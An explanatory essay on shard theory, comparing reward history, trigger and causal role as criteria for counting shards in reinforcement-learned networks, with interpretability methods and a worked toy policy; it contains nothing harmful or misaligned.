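# When reward history, trigger and causal role disagree about what counts as one shard

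## What is a shard, and what are the three ways to tell one shard from another?

Shard theory is a research programme about how training by reward gives a brain, or an artificial neural network, its motives. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set it out in a 2022 essay that applied ideas from machine learning to human values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, summarises the theory's core claim that human values are influences on decision-making that past rewards have formed and particular contexts activate. Pope and Turner call these influences shards. On this picture, a person has many partial motives, such as one to do with friends and another to do with sweet food, rather than a single ranking of all possible outcomes, and different situations bring out different motives.

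Shard theory needs a way to count shards. If two pieces of a network both help an agent get juice, are they one shard or two? The answer could depend on which rewards built the pieces, what activates them, or what they make the agent do, and Pope and Turner's account mentions all three. To see why these criteria might give different counts, it helps to know what a reward does to a network.

### What a reward changes

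In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a number called a reward, which an algorithm uses to adjust the agent's policy. The policy is a function that takes in what the agent observes and outputs a probability for each available action. OpenAI's *Part 3: Intro to Policy Optimization*, a chapter of an online course, builds a policy in a few lines of code. A neural network takes in the observation and outputs one score per action, a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the program draws an action at random according to those probabilities. Everything the policy has learned is stored in the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns observations into scores.

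An early and simple way of adjusting the weights is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Without the discounting of later rewards, and with a baseline (explained below), the rule in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) comes to this for an episode of $T$ steps:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(G_t - b(s_t)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

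Here $\theta$ is the weights and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a positive number that sets the step size. At time $t$ the agent observed $s_t$ and took action $a_t$, which the policy had given probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. $G_t$ is the reward it collected from then on, and the baseline $b(s_t)$ is usually an estimate of the reward it could have expected. The last term is the direction of weight change that raises the action's log-probability fastest. If $G_t$ is above the baseline, the weights move in that direction and the action becomes more likely on that observation; if $G_t$ is below it, the action becomes less likely. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives much the same rule for robots, as does Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) for language models.

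Suppose a policy can grasp or not grasp, and gives grasping a probability of 0.2 when a juice pouch is in view. It happens to grasp, and the outcome beats the baseline by 1. If the algorithm could adjust the two scores directly with a learning rate of 0.5, the score for grasping would rise by 0.4, the other would fall by 0.4, and the probability of grasping the next time the pouch came into view would be about 0.36. In a real network, the algorithm instead adjusts the weights that produced the scores. It changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in that weight would have altered the log-probability of the action taken, so a weight that could have made no difference on that occasion doesn't change.

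A reward event is one occasion on which reward changes the weights in this way. Shard theorists call it a "reinforcement event". Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) illustrates one with a bite of pizza. The taste releases reward in the brain, and credit assignment, the process that works out what was responsible, strengthens the thoughts that came before: that it would be fun to see friends, that the pizza shop is near, that you take out your wallet at a cash register, that you bite when the slice is close to your mouth. Each thought becomes more likely in similar situations. None of these thoughts has to be about reward, and Turner's main point is that a system trained by reward will not, in general, come to pursue reward itself.

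Turner's essay originally claimed that in policy-gradient methods, the family that includes REINFORCE, reward strengthens the computations that preceded it. In November 2022 he added a note that this is not true in general, and that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. For instance, the algorithm may make grasping more likely by weakening a circuit (a set of connected parts of the network that together carry out an identifiable computation) that was holding the arm back. The reward then changes a circuit that did nothing to bring it about, which matters for anyone who wants to sort computations by the rewards behind them.

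Credit also spreads widely. OpenAI explains that in the simplest version of the algorithm, every action in an episode gets credit for all the reward in it, including reward that arrived before the action. The usual fix counts only later reward, but it still gives a good deal of credit to incidental actions along the way. David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022), an early exposition of the theory, says that a crude reward system in the brain will likewise strengthen random jitters along with the movements that mattered. Udell expects the jitters to fade because they do not lead to reward reliably enough to keep gaining strength.

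### The baby and the juice pouch

Pope and Turner give the example of a baby whose genes have wired up reward circuitry that responds to sugar and whose cortex, they assume, starts out more or less random. When the baby drinks from a juice pouch, the sugar triggers the reward, and credit assignment strengthens the computations that led to it, such as one that amounts to "if there is a juice pouch in front of me, grab it". The baby is then a little more likely to grab the next pouch, which brings more sugar and strengthens the computation again. Other computations can join this one. If remembering drinking juice has tended to produce plans that end with juice, the habit of calling up that memory gets stronger too.

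After a while the baby has what Pope and Turner call a juice-shard. They define a shard of value as the "contextually activated computations which are downstream of similar historical reinforcement events". A subshard is a contextually activated part of a shard, such as the grabbing rule. Because a subshard has its own trigger and history, the definition allows us to count it as a small shard. Udell more or less does this when he calls a single circuit that reaches for visible red disks both a simple shard and a subshard, though he describes a typical shard as many chained subshards.

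Several shards are often active at once. The baby may see both the juice and an adult it would like to play with, and be unable to go to both. Pope and Turner call the process that settles such conflicts "bidding". The juice-shard bids for plans that lead to juice, meaning that when it is active, it fires in the way that made such plans more likely to go ahead in the past. The word is a metaphor, and no part of the brain has to represent an offer or want to win. A shard does not have to plan, either, and may only bring the pouch to the attention of whatever does the planning. The simple policy described earlier has no separate planner, so a bid there can only raise or lower the scores of the available actions.

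### Three criteria in one passage

Pope and Turner do not present a list of criteria for telling shards apart. But each element of their account suggests a rule for when two components belong together, a component being any piece of the network small enough to be grouped with others:

- "Downstream of similar historical reinforcement events" suggests a history criterion: components belong to one shard if similar reward events built them.
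- "Contextually activated" suggests a trigger criterion: components belong to one shard if the same contexts activate them.
- The juice-shard consists of the influences that steer the baby towards juice, which suggests a causal-role criterion: components belong to one shard if, when active, they push decisions the same way.

Read strictly, the definition groups a shard's members by reward history alone. The word "similar" describes only the reward events. "Contextually activated" means that every member has a trigger, but the members need not share one. Steering appears only in the example. Most readers remember the example, though, and it would be odd to call something a juice-shard if its members did not steer towards juice.

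Other expositions weight the elements differently. Udell defines shards as contextually activated computations that steer behaviour. He explains at length how reward creates them but leaves reward out of the definition. A forum wiki's entry on *Shard Theory* (2023) defines them the same way, adding only afterwards that reward makes them more likely to fire again. CHAI keeps the rewards but drops the word "similar". That omission matters because every learned computation in a policy trained entirely by reward is downstream of some reward event, so without "similar" the history criterion would put them all into one shard.

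Juice and lollipops set off the same sugar-sensing circuitry, so their histories are alike in the reward involved, but they differ in what the baby was looking at and doing when the reward came. The definition of a shard does not settle which comparison determines whether the baby has one shard for sweet things or two.

Pope and Turner use "context" for the inputs that reach a circuit, which can differ a great deal from the scene outside. A child in a dark room can't see a juice pouch, but remembering the juice in the kitchen can supply the input that activates the juice-shard. In Udell's example, a baby learns to reach for lollipops through a circuit that responds to a bright red disk in the middle of the visual field, and presumably any such disk would activate it. He adds that a shard can respond only to something the network can detect. "When there is a lollipop" therefore describes the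 trigger in the observer's terms, and the circuit may be responding to something simpler.

The criteria also disagree about Udell's baby. Suppose it cries loudly, an adult brings a lollipop near, and the baby sees the red disk, reaches, and tastes sugar. Credit assignment strengthens the crying and the reaching together, so their histories overlap on this occasion, which counts towards making them one shard. Their triggers differ, since the reaching circuit needs a red disk in view and the crying circuit was active before there was one. The circuits also push different actions, since one controls the lungs and the other the arm, but both help to bring about the same result. The causal-role criterion therefore gives two shards if "the same way" refers to movements and one if it refers to outcomes. Udell does not discuss how many shards this makes; he is explaining how simple computations chain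 into larger ones.

Pope and Turner also claim that shards fire most strongly in the kinds of situation in which reward strengthened them. If that holds, someone who knows a shard's history can predict its trigger. They should also be able to predict its causal role, because reward strengthened the behaviour that had led to it in those situations. Sorting shards by past rewards, present triggers or present effects would then usually produce the same groups, and it would do no harm to define shards by one criterion and recognise them by another.

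Pope and Turner offer this as a conjecture. The update formula gives it some support, since the algorithm computes each change from observations the agent actually had and targets the actions taken on those observations. But the same weights also help determine what the policy does on new observations, and nothing in the formula confines the change to the old situations. How far the change spreads depends on the network and what it had learned before. The conjecture could easily be right for most shards and wrong for some, and the choice of criterion makes a difference only for the exceptions.

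### Why the count matters

In December 2022 Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher sympathetic to much of shard theory, complained that it had no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for identifying an agent's shards from a description of the agent. He was unsure how he would find one in a neural network or in himself. He also objected that the account of bidding did not specify what form the bids take, how much weight each shard has, or how the bids combine into an action. He urged the theorists to produce a working definition, even a toy one, and suggested looking for shards in small trained agents. Researchers have since proposed ways to do this, but any procedure has to group components by some criterion, and the definition of a shard allows more than one.

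Suppose a team trains a network to run through mazes, rewards it only for reaching a piece of cheese, and always puts the cheese in the top right corner during training. The team then switches off some of the network's components (ablation) and announces, "We removed the cheese shard."

By the history criterion, the team has switched off everything that the cheese rewards built. There were no other rewards, so this includes heading for the corner and getting round walls, and the agent should do about as badly as it did before training. By the trigger criterion, the team has switched off whatever becomes active when cheese is in view. The agent should behave as if the maze were empty, so it may well go to the top right-hand corner as before. By the causal-role criterion, the team has switched off whatever pushed the agent's moves towards the cheese wherever it lay, regardless of origin or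 trigger. The agent should still find its way through mazes, and it may still detect cheese, but cheese in an unusual place should no longer change its route.

The original network had one shard by reward history, but at least two by trigger and by causal role if separate circuits sent the agent to the corner and to the cheese. The difference would also affect how anyone checked the team's work. Someone who tested the agent only in the training mazes, with the cheese in its usual corner, could see it walk straight to the cheese after either of the last two removals and conclude that the ablation had failed.

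## How can each criterion be applied to a trained network?

The team in the maze example had to decide which components to switch off, and they could not have got a list from the definition of a shard. Making that list for a real network requires a way to measure how similar two components are in history, trigger or causal role. Each measurement is easy to define but involves choices that can change the number of shards.

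### Grouping by weight updates

In a short post, *Operationalizing the definition of a shard* (2025), Jacob Drori tries to make the history criterion precise enough to code. He starts from Pope and Turner's definition and chooses readings of its terms that he admits are somewhat arbitrary. He interprets "contextually activated computations" as directions in parameter space, which are patterns of change across the network's weights. He isn't sure when two reward events count as similar, so he compares the weight updates they produced. Each update is a list of numbers, one per weight, and standard tools can sort such lists into clusters.

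Drori's choice of tool is a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its input out of a few reusable parts. In a common form, it turns an input $u$ into a rebuilt version $\hat u$ in two steps:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wu + b), \qquad \hat u = c + \sum_k f_k\, d_k$$

The first step computes a strength $f_k$ for each of many "latents", with ReLU turning negative values into zero. The second adds up learned directions $d_k$, each multiplied by its strength. Training brings $\hat u$ close to $u$ while keeping most of the strengths at zero on any one input. Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders on the activity inside a language model, but Drori would train one on weight updates:

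1. Train a policy by reinforcement learning and save each change to its weights.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on the saved changes.
3. For each latent, collect the updates on which it is active. These form a cluster, and updates in the same cluster count as similar.
4. Call the latent's direction $d_k$ a shard.

An update can belong to several clusters. Suppose the update after a drink of juice is $0.9\,d_1 + 0.2\,d_2$ and the update after a lollipop is $0.8\,d_1 + 0.5\,d_3$. The baby then has one shard that both sweets strengthened ($d_1$), one that only the juice strengthened ($d_2$) and one that only the lollipop strengthened ($d_3$). This is one possible answer to whether juice and lollipops make one shard or two.

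Comparing updates raises problems that Drori doesn't discuss. The same reward can produce different updates early and late in training, because the update depends on the current weights. Training code for large models also usually averages many episodes into one update. Many teams use Adam, an optimiser that blends the latest gradient (the direction of weight change computed from the latest episodes) with a running average of earlier ones. By default, the latest gradient gets a weight of only a tenth. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, found that during reinforcement learning the running average pointed in a direction almost unrelated to the latest gradient. An update saved from such a run would therefore largely reflect earlier rewards. Saving a separate gradient for each episode would keep the reward events apart but take far more storage.

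The first of Drori's three obstacles is storage. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 14 gigabytes in a common 16-bit format, so storing a thousand updates would require about 14 terabytes. He suggests studying a small subset of the weights, or training the autoencoder alongside the policy and keeping only the most recent updates. The autoencoder would also be very large, since each of its directions has as many entries as the policy has weights. To reduce its size, he suggests L3D, a method that builds the encoder and decoder out of much smaller matrices.

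The remaining obstacle is that a hundred or so directions may not be enough to rebuild an update accurately. Drori thinks this problem may not arise in practice. Many people expect reinforcement learning on a language model to only turn a few existing circuits up or down, and he cites a finding that such training changes few of the weights.

### How much of the network does reward change?

That finding comes from *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. It counted a parameter (here, a weight) as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. Between 68.5% and 96% of parameters were unchanged, depending on the model. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The team then repeated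 two of the reinforcement learning runs while freezing every parameter that hadn't changed the first time, and got nearly identical models.

They also checked whether different runs change the same parameters. If $I_1$ and $I_2$ are the sets of parameters that two runs changed, the overlap from the first run's side is

$$o_1 = \frac{|I_1 \cap I_2|}{|I_1|}$$

and $o_2$ divides by $|I_2|$ instead. The two figures differ when one run changed more parameters than the other.

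| What differed between the runs | Overlap ($o_1$, $o_2$) | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 60.5%, 60.6% | 36.7%, 36.7% |
| Training data | 26.7%, 67.1% | 14.6%, 36.7% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1%, 33.2% | 23.0%, 12.9% |

Mukherjee and colleagues were not studying shards, but the overlap they found both helps and complicates the history criterion. Reward seems to change only a small part of the network, but runs trained on different data changed much of the same part. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, found the same with five runs that started from one model and used different data and algorithms. In a middle layer, of the parameters that at least one of two runs had changed, both had changed 55% to 60%, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. They argue that the structure of the pretrained network influences where the changes occur,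 largely regardless of the data. When they rotated the weights in a way that preserved the network's function, the effect disappeared. If they are right, the location of a change reveals more about the network than about the reward, so a history method has to examine the direction and size of the change, as Drori's does.

Zhu and colleagues also dispute what the sparsity means. Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight disappears in rounding. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that although about 99% of parameters get a non-zero gradient at each step, about 99% look the same after rounding. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports that repeating the training in a 32-bit format removed the sparsity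 without changing the models' performance. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports the same dependence on number format in a 30-billion-parameter model. Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding exaggerates the sparsity but don't think it is the whole explanation. The training code they examined adds up small changes in 32-bit format, so something else must keep the visible changes in the same regions.

The set of changed parameters also depends on the optimiser. In the maths runs of *Do We Need Adam?*, plain gradient descent changed fewer than 0.1% of parameters and a version of Adam changed about 9%, but the resulting models scored about equally well. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) let training change only a random 1% of parameters. They tried 20 random subsets, which had almost no parameters in common, and training nearly any of them matched or beat full training.

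Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, picked out the 0.1% of parameters to which the model's output was most sensitive before training, without using the reward. Training only those parameters gave 85% of the improvement from full training, much more than training random subsets of the same size. But they also say that the subset that supports learning need not be unique. The same rewards can apparently build much the same skill in different weights, so applying the history criterion requires records from the training run.

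This leaves Drori's third obstacle open. He needs updates to combine a few directions. That is possible even though most weights move a little at full precision, because an update can change every weight and still lie along a single direction. In a somewhat encouraging result, Adewuyi and colleagues estimated that about 44 directions captured nearly all of the variation that mattered in a 490-million-parameter model learning to sort names. But that is one small model on one narrow task, and a policy with many different skills would presumably need more directions.

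### Grouping by trigger

The trigger criterion needs no training records. One runs the finished network on a sample of observations $D$ and notes how active each component is. If $a_i(x)$ is the activity of component $i$ on observation $x$, and $\tau$ is a threshold, the component's trigger set is

$$T_i = \{x \in D : a_i(x) > \tau\}$$

and the overlap between two components is the intersection over union of their trigger sets:

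$$J(i,j) = \frac{|T_i \cap T_j|}{|T_i \cup T_j|}$$

The overlap is 1 if exactly the same observations activate both components, and 0 if no observation does. It can depend heavily on the threshold. Suppose the sample has 100 observations, and two components respond to them like this:

| Observations | Activity of A | Activity of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 with a juice pouch | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 40 with other red packaging | 0.4 | 0.1 |
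| 50 with neither | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.5, A and B each activate only on the pouches, so the overlap is 1. At 0.2, A has 50 observations in its trigger set and B has 10, so the overlap is 0.2. At 0.05, both have the same 50, and the overlap is 1 again. The overlap depends just as much on the sample. With the threshold at 0.2, removing 30 of the 40 red packages raises the overlap to 0.5, and removing all of them raises it to 1, though the network hasn't changed. A sample drawn only from training will also miss any trigger the agent first meets after training.

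A single threshold for the whole network is hard to defend. In many networks, doubling a channel's activity and halving its outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged but changes which observations pass the threshold. One could give each component its own threshold, such as the level it exceeds on 5% of observations, but then every component has a trigger set of the same size, however narrow or broad its real trigger is. Unrelated components also overlap by chance, and the amount depends on how often they are active. Two that are each active on half of the observations will have an overlap of about a third, while two that are each active on 1% will have an overlap of about 0.005.

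Even a good measure of overlap only compares pairs of components, so it doesn't settle how to group them. Suppose A is active on observations 1 to 4, B on 2 to 5, and C on 3 to 6. The overlap is 0.6 between A and B and between B and C, but only 0.33 between A and C. If components with an overlap above 0.5 belong together, B belongs with both A and C, even though A and C don't belong together. A partition would need a further rule for such cases. Drori avoids the problem for reward history by letting clusters overlap.

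### Grouping by effect on decisions

To measure a component's causal role, one ablates it and sees how the policy's action probabilities change:

$$\Delta_i(a \mid x) = \pi(a \mid x) - \pi_{-i}(a \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_{-i}$ is the policy with component $i$ ablated. A positive value means the component was making action $a$ more likely on observation $x$. If the baby grasps with probability 0.36 with the component and 0.2 without it, the effect on grasping is 0.16. Two components have similar causal roles if, on the observations where they are active, they raise and lower the probabilities of the same actions in similar proportions.

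The result of ablating a component depends on what replaces its activity. Setting the activity to zero may put the rest of the network in a state that never occurred in training, while setting it to its average leaves part of the component's usual influence in place. Comparing changes in scores is safer than comparing changes in probabilities, because the same change in scores can change a probability by very different amounts. For example, a component that adds 1 to the difference between the scores for grasping and not grasping will raise the probability of grasping from 0.5 to 0.73, but from 0.99 only to about 0.996. If either of two components is enough to make the baby grasp, ablating one may change nothing, so the experimenter has to ablate both to see what they do.

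The formula also compares immediate actions, whereas a circuit that steers towards cheese will push left in one maze and right in another. To capture causal role in the sense of outcomes, one can run whole episodes and compare how often they end in some outcome $G$:

$$\Delta_i(G) = P(G \mid \pi) - P(G \mid \pi_{-i})$$

This test has the opposite weakness. A component that gets the agent round walls also makes it more likely to reach the cheese, so it will score well even if it has nothing to do with cheese. To rule this out, the experimenter would have to move the cheese and see whether the component's influence on the route changes with its position.

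### Where do the components come from?

All these measures require components to compare. Built-in parts, such as channels or attention heads, are easy to use, but they may not match the components that matter, because a network can spread one computation over many neurons and use the same neuron in several computations.

Parameter decomposition tries to find better components. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun et al., 2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and looks for simpler vectors, the components, that add up to it. Only a few of them should be necessary on any one input. APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters on a given input, then runs the network with only the most important ones and adjusts them until the output matches the original network's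 (*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, 2025).

Each APD component takes up as much memory as the whole network. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) and its successors use much smaller components, rank-one matrices that each respond to one pattern in the input and write one pattern to the output. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applies SPD to GPT-2 small, an early language model. Ablating one or two of these components made the model less likely to connect Tiger Woods with golf and left unrelated facts largely intact. This is the causal-role measurement from the previous section, applied to words instead of actions, although the evaluation was qualitative and covered few tasks.

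The next method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), comes from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq et al., 2026), which decomposes a small language model, including its attention layers. The paper's announcement describes the method as more or less ready for larger models. In *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same 67-million-parameter model, training worked better when the experimenter restricted it to a single piece that seemed to deal only with German. This is weak evidence that the piece corresponds to something real. Larger models have so far been harder to decompose. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) tests VPD and a rival method it proposes on models of up to 8 billion parameters, but uses only one weight matrix from each.

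The way these methods choose components can bias a count of shards. Bushnaq and colleagues describe their components as parts of a weight matrix with similar downstream causal effects. The search also favours components that matter on few inputs, which tends to give each one a narrow trigger. Causal role and trigger therefore influence which components are found, before anyone groups them into shards, but training history does not. If juice and lollipops had strengthened the same reaching movement on separate occasions, a decomposition could return that movement as one component, leaving no separate components to distinguish by history. Drori's autoencoder doesn't have this bias because it works on the updates themselves. None of these researchers discusses the problem, but it follows from what their methods optimise.

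The search for components could also fail because the network has none. Perhaps each reward event slightly raises or lowers the probability of every action by adjusting weights throughout the network, producing one tightly coupled circuit. All three criteria would then tend to give a single shard, but they would agree only because the network had no separate parts to distinguish. Or the network might have separate parts of a different kind. It could first classify its situation and then select one suitable action. Its parts would then be competing interpretations of the situation, and none would bid for an action.

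One reply is that a network can look tangled when described neuron by neuron and still separate into distinct parts under another description, which parameter decomposition tries to find. Goodfire's *Interpreting LM Parameters* reports that a small fraction of the pieces found by VPD, its decomposition method, can account for the language model's behaviour on any given input. If the model were a single tangle, most of the pieces should have been necessary for most inputs. However, VPD was designed to find this kind of decomposition, and success on one small language model doesn't settle what reward does to a policy.

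### Many circuits that fit equally well

Even if a network can be divided into parts, there may be more than one way to divide it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The team ran every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network removed and found 85 subnetworks, or circuits, that computed the function perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

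They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. Exclusive-or can be computed in several ways. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 but not both, and another checks for "the first but not the second" or "the second but not the first". The team tested two algorithms and found 159 ways to match one or the other to the network's neurons, all of which were consistent with every intervention they tried.

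As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to about 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Two teams looking for "the cheese circuit" could therefore find different sets of components that each pass the test. This ambiguity doesn't directly affect the ablation formula, because the component and the replacement value together determine the effect on the probabilities. Méloux and colleagues tested whether a circuit is sufficient by removing everything else, whereas ablation tests whether a component is necessary by removing it. A network with several routes to the same answer will have many sufficient circuits, but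 a team can reject some of them by also checking that the excluded components make little difference. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests along these lines. They doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would be enough, since it seems arbitrary to reject an explanation for involving one more neuron than its rival.

VPD builds in a demanding test of this type. The pieces it keeps must preserve the network's behaviour even when many of the others are ablated, according to a summary from MATS, a research training programme. VPD's developers say their work casts some doubt on the subnetworks that most other methods find (LessWrong (Curated & Popular), 2026, narration). A stricter test should leave fewer candidates, though not necessarily only one. The ambiguity may be peculiar to toy networks, but Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who believes this needs to show why it would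 disappear at scale.

They also consider the pragmatic view that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it lets people predict and control the network. That would be enough for a team that only wants to stop the agent from going after cheese, because the team could use any set of components whose removal has that effect. It is less helpful to a team that wants to know how many shards the agent has, since the number could depend on which of the valid circuits the team found.

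## How do the criteria come apart in a policy small enough to calculate?

When two groupings of a real network disagree, the disagreement may come from the measurements, since thresholds, replacement values and the choice of components all affect the result. An invented policy avoids this problem because its inventor decides what built each component, what activates it and what it does. The policy below, which nobody has trained, shows that the three criteria can disagree completely, but it gives no evidence of how often they do in real networks.

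### Four components at a fork

An agent stands at a fork and goes left or right. Either a light is on or a tone is sounding, never both. Training has two phases. In the food phase, food lies to the left when the light is on and to the right when the tone sounds, and reward can change only two components, $u_1$ and $u_2$. The trainer then freezes these and rewards the agent for reaching an exit, which is always on the opposite side from where the food was. This phase changes only $u_3$ and $u_4$. By the end, the policy looks like this:

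| Component | Reward that built it | Active when | Pushes | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ | Food | Light is on | Left | 2 |
| $u_2$ | Food | Tone sounds | Right | 1 |
| $u_3$ | Exit | Tone sounds | Left | 1 |
| $u_4$ | Exit | Light is on | Right | 1 |

The score for each action is the sum of the active pushes towards it, and the usual softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities. With only two actions, the probability depends only on the difference $d(x)$ between the score for left and the score for right:

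$$P(\text{left} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d(x)}}$$

When the light is on, $u_1$ pushes left with strength 2 and $u_4$ pushes right with strength 1. The difference is 1, so the agent goes left with probability 0.731. When the tone plays, $u_3$ and $u_2$ cancel out, so the probability of going left is 0.5.

### Two shards each time, but never the same two

The history criterion groups $u_1$ with $u_2$ and $u_3$ with $u_4$. The trigger criterion groups $u_1$ with $u_4$, which both respond to the light, and $u_2$ with $u_3$. The causal-role criterion groups $u_1$ with $u_3$, which both push left, and $u_2$ with $u_4$. No two criteria group the same pair together. Comparing only the number of shards would miss this disagreement, because each criterion finds two shards of two components.

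This takes "push decisions the same way" to mean pushing the same action. If it means promoting the same outcome, the result depends on where the food and the exit are. With the food where it was in training, $u_1$ and $u_2$ push the agent towards it and $u_3$ and $u_4$ push towards the exit, so the causal-role groups would match the history groups. That is roughly what Pope and Turner would expect of a food-shard. If someone swapped the food and the exit, the groups would stay the same, but the components that food built would lead to the exit and the others to the food.

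The Rand index, a standard measure of agreement between two partitions, is the share of pairs that both partitions group together or both keep apart. Four components make six pairs. History alone groups two of these pairs, trigger alone groups another two, and both criteria keep the remaining two apart. The Rand index for history and trigger is therefore 2/6, or 1/3, and comparing either criterion with causal role gives the same figure.

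All of that 1/3 comes from pairs that neither criterion groups together. With more groups, such agreement can make the index look high. *Minimum adjusted Rand index for two clusterings of a given size* (Chacón and Rastrojo, 2020) discusses two partitions of 13 objects into five groups each. No pair is together in both, but 56 of the 78 pairs are apart in both, so the Rand index is 0.72.

The adjusted Rand index corrects for this by comparing the result with what chance would produce. If $R$ is the Rand index and $E$ is its average over random partitions with the same group sizes, then

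$$\text{adjusted index} = \frac{R - E}{1 - E}$$

The adjusted Rand index is 1 for identical partitions and averages 0 for chance agreement. Four components can form two pairs in three ways. A random pairing has a one in three chance of matching the history partition, which gives a Rand index of 1. Either of the other two pairings gives 1/3, so the average is 5/9. A pairing that differs from the history partition therefore has an adjusted index of $(1/3 - 5/9)/(1 - 5/9) = -1/2$.

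Chacón and Rastrojo show that no two partitions of any set can score below $-1/2$, so the criteria disagree here as much as the index allows. The lowest possible score is closer to zero when there are more groups, and is about $-0.385$ for two partitions with five groups each. *Normalised clustering accuracy* (2022) warns that negative scores are hard to interpret for this reason. Anyone comparing shard partitions of a real network should report the lowest possible score alongside the actual one.

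### Three different removals

Each criterion groups $u_1$ with different components, so "remove the shard containing $u_1$" describes three different ablations. The table gives the probability of going left after setting each group's pushes to zero, including the groups that don't contain $u_1$.

| Group removed | P(left) in light | P(left) in tone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.731 | 0.500 |
| Food: $u_1, u_2$ | 0.269 | 0.731 |
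| Light: $u_1, u_4$ | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Left: $u_1, u_3$ | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| Exit: $u_3, u_4$ | 0.881 | 0.269 |
| Tone: $u_2, u_3$ | 0.731 | 0.500 |
| Right: $u_2, u_4$ | 0.881 | 0.731 |

Removing the food group leaves only what the agent learned from the exit, so it mostly heads for the exit in both contexts. Removing the light group makes it indifferent in the light. Removing the left group makes it favour going right in both contexts. Removing the food group and removing the left group both give 0.269 in the light, so a team could tell them apart only by also testing with the tone.

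Removing the tone group changes neither probability, even though both of its components are active, because their effects are equal and opposite. Removing either one alone would show an effect. The reverse happens when either of two components is enough on its own, since only removing both then has an effect. An experimenter therefore needs to test removing components both singly and together before concluding that a group is inactive.

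The figures also depend on setting the pushes to zero. Suppose the light and the tone are equally common and the experimenter instead replaces each push with its average across the two contexts. Removing the food group then leaves a constant push of 1 to the left and 0.5 to the right. The probability of going left becomes 0.378 in the light and 0.818 in the tone, compared with 0.269 and 0.731 in the table.

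### Punishing one wrong turn

A partition might also help predict what further training will do. Suppose all four strengths can now change. The agent goes right in the light and receives a reward of $-1$, and the trainer takes one policy-gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 and a baseline of zero.

For a softmax policy, Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, gives the change that such a step aims to make to each score. If $c$ is the action taken, $o$ is any other action and $A$ is the reward relative to the baseline, then

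$$\Delta z_c = \eta\,(1 - P_c)\,A, \qquad \Delta z_o = -\eta\, P_o\, A$$

The agent had a 0.269 probability of going right, so the score for right should change by $0.1 \times 0.731 \times (-1) = -0.073$. The score for left should change by $+0.073$, because the changes always add up to zero. How these changes affect the weights depends on the architecture. Here, the score for left in the light is $u_1$ and the score for right is $u_4$, so $u_1$ rises to 2.073 and $u_4$ falls to 0.927. The probability of going left in the light becomes 0.759.

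Nothing changes in the tone. More generally, if a softmax policy has separate parameters for each state, an action taken in one state gives a zero gradient for the parameters of every other state. The proof of this general result is left to students in a University of Mannheim exercise sheet.

The trigger criterion predicted that $u_1$ and $u_4$ would change, because they are the two components that respond to the light. The one that pushes towards the punished action got weaker and its opponent got stronger, as their causal roles predicted. Reward history didn't help predict the changes, since only one of the two components that food built changed, and only one of the two that the exit built.

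### The same step with a shared gain

Now suppose the food phase had trained a single gain $a$ that multiplies the output of both food components, so that $u_1 = 2a$ and $u_2 = a$. At $a = 1$ the strengths are the same as before, so the two versions of the policy have the same probabilities, three partitions and ablation table. No test that doesn't change the weights could distinguish them.

The trainer punishes the same right turn, and $u_4$ again falls by 0.073. But raising $a$ by one unit raises the score for left in the light by two, so the gradient for $a$ is twice what it was for $u_1$, and $a$ rises by 0.146 to 1.146. The probability of going left in the light becomes 0.797. In the tone, $u_2$ is now 1.146 and $u_3$ is still 1, so punishing the right turn in the light has raised the probability of going right in the tone from 0.5 to 0.536.

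To see where this effect comes from, take each trainable parameter and write down how much a small increase in it would change $d(x)$ in each context:

| Parameter | Effect on $d$ in light | Effect on $d$ in tone |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $+2$ | $-1$ |
| $u_3$ | 0 | $+1$ |
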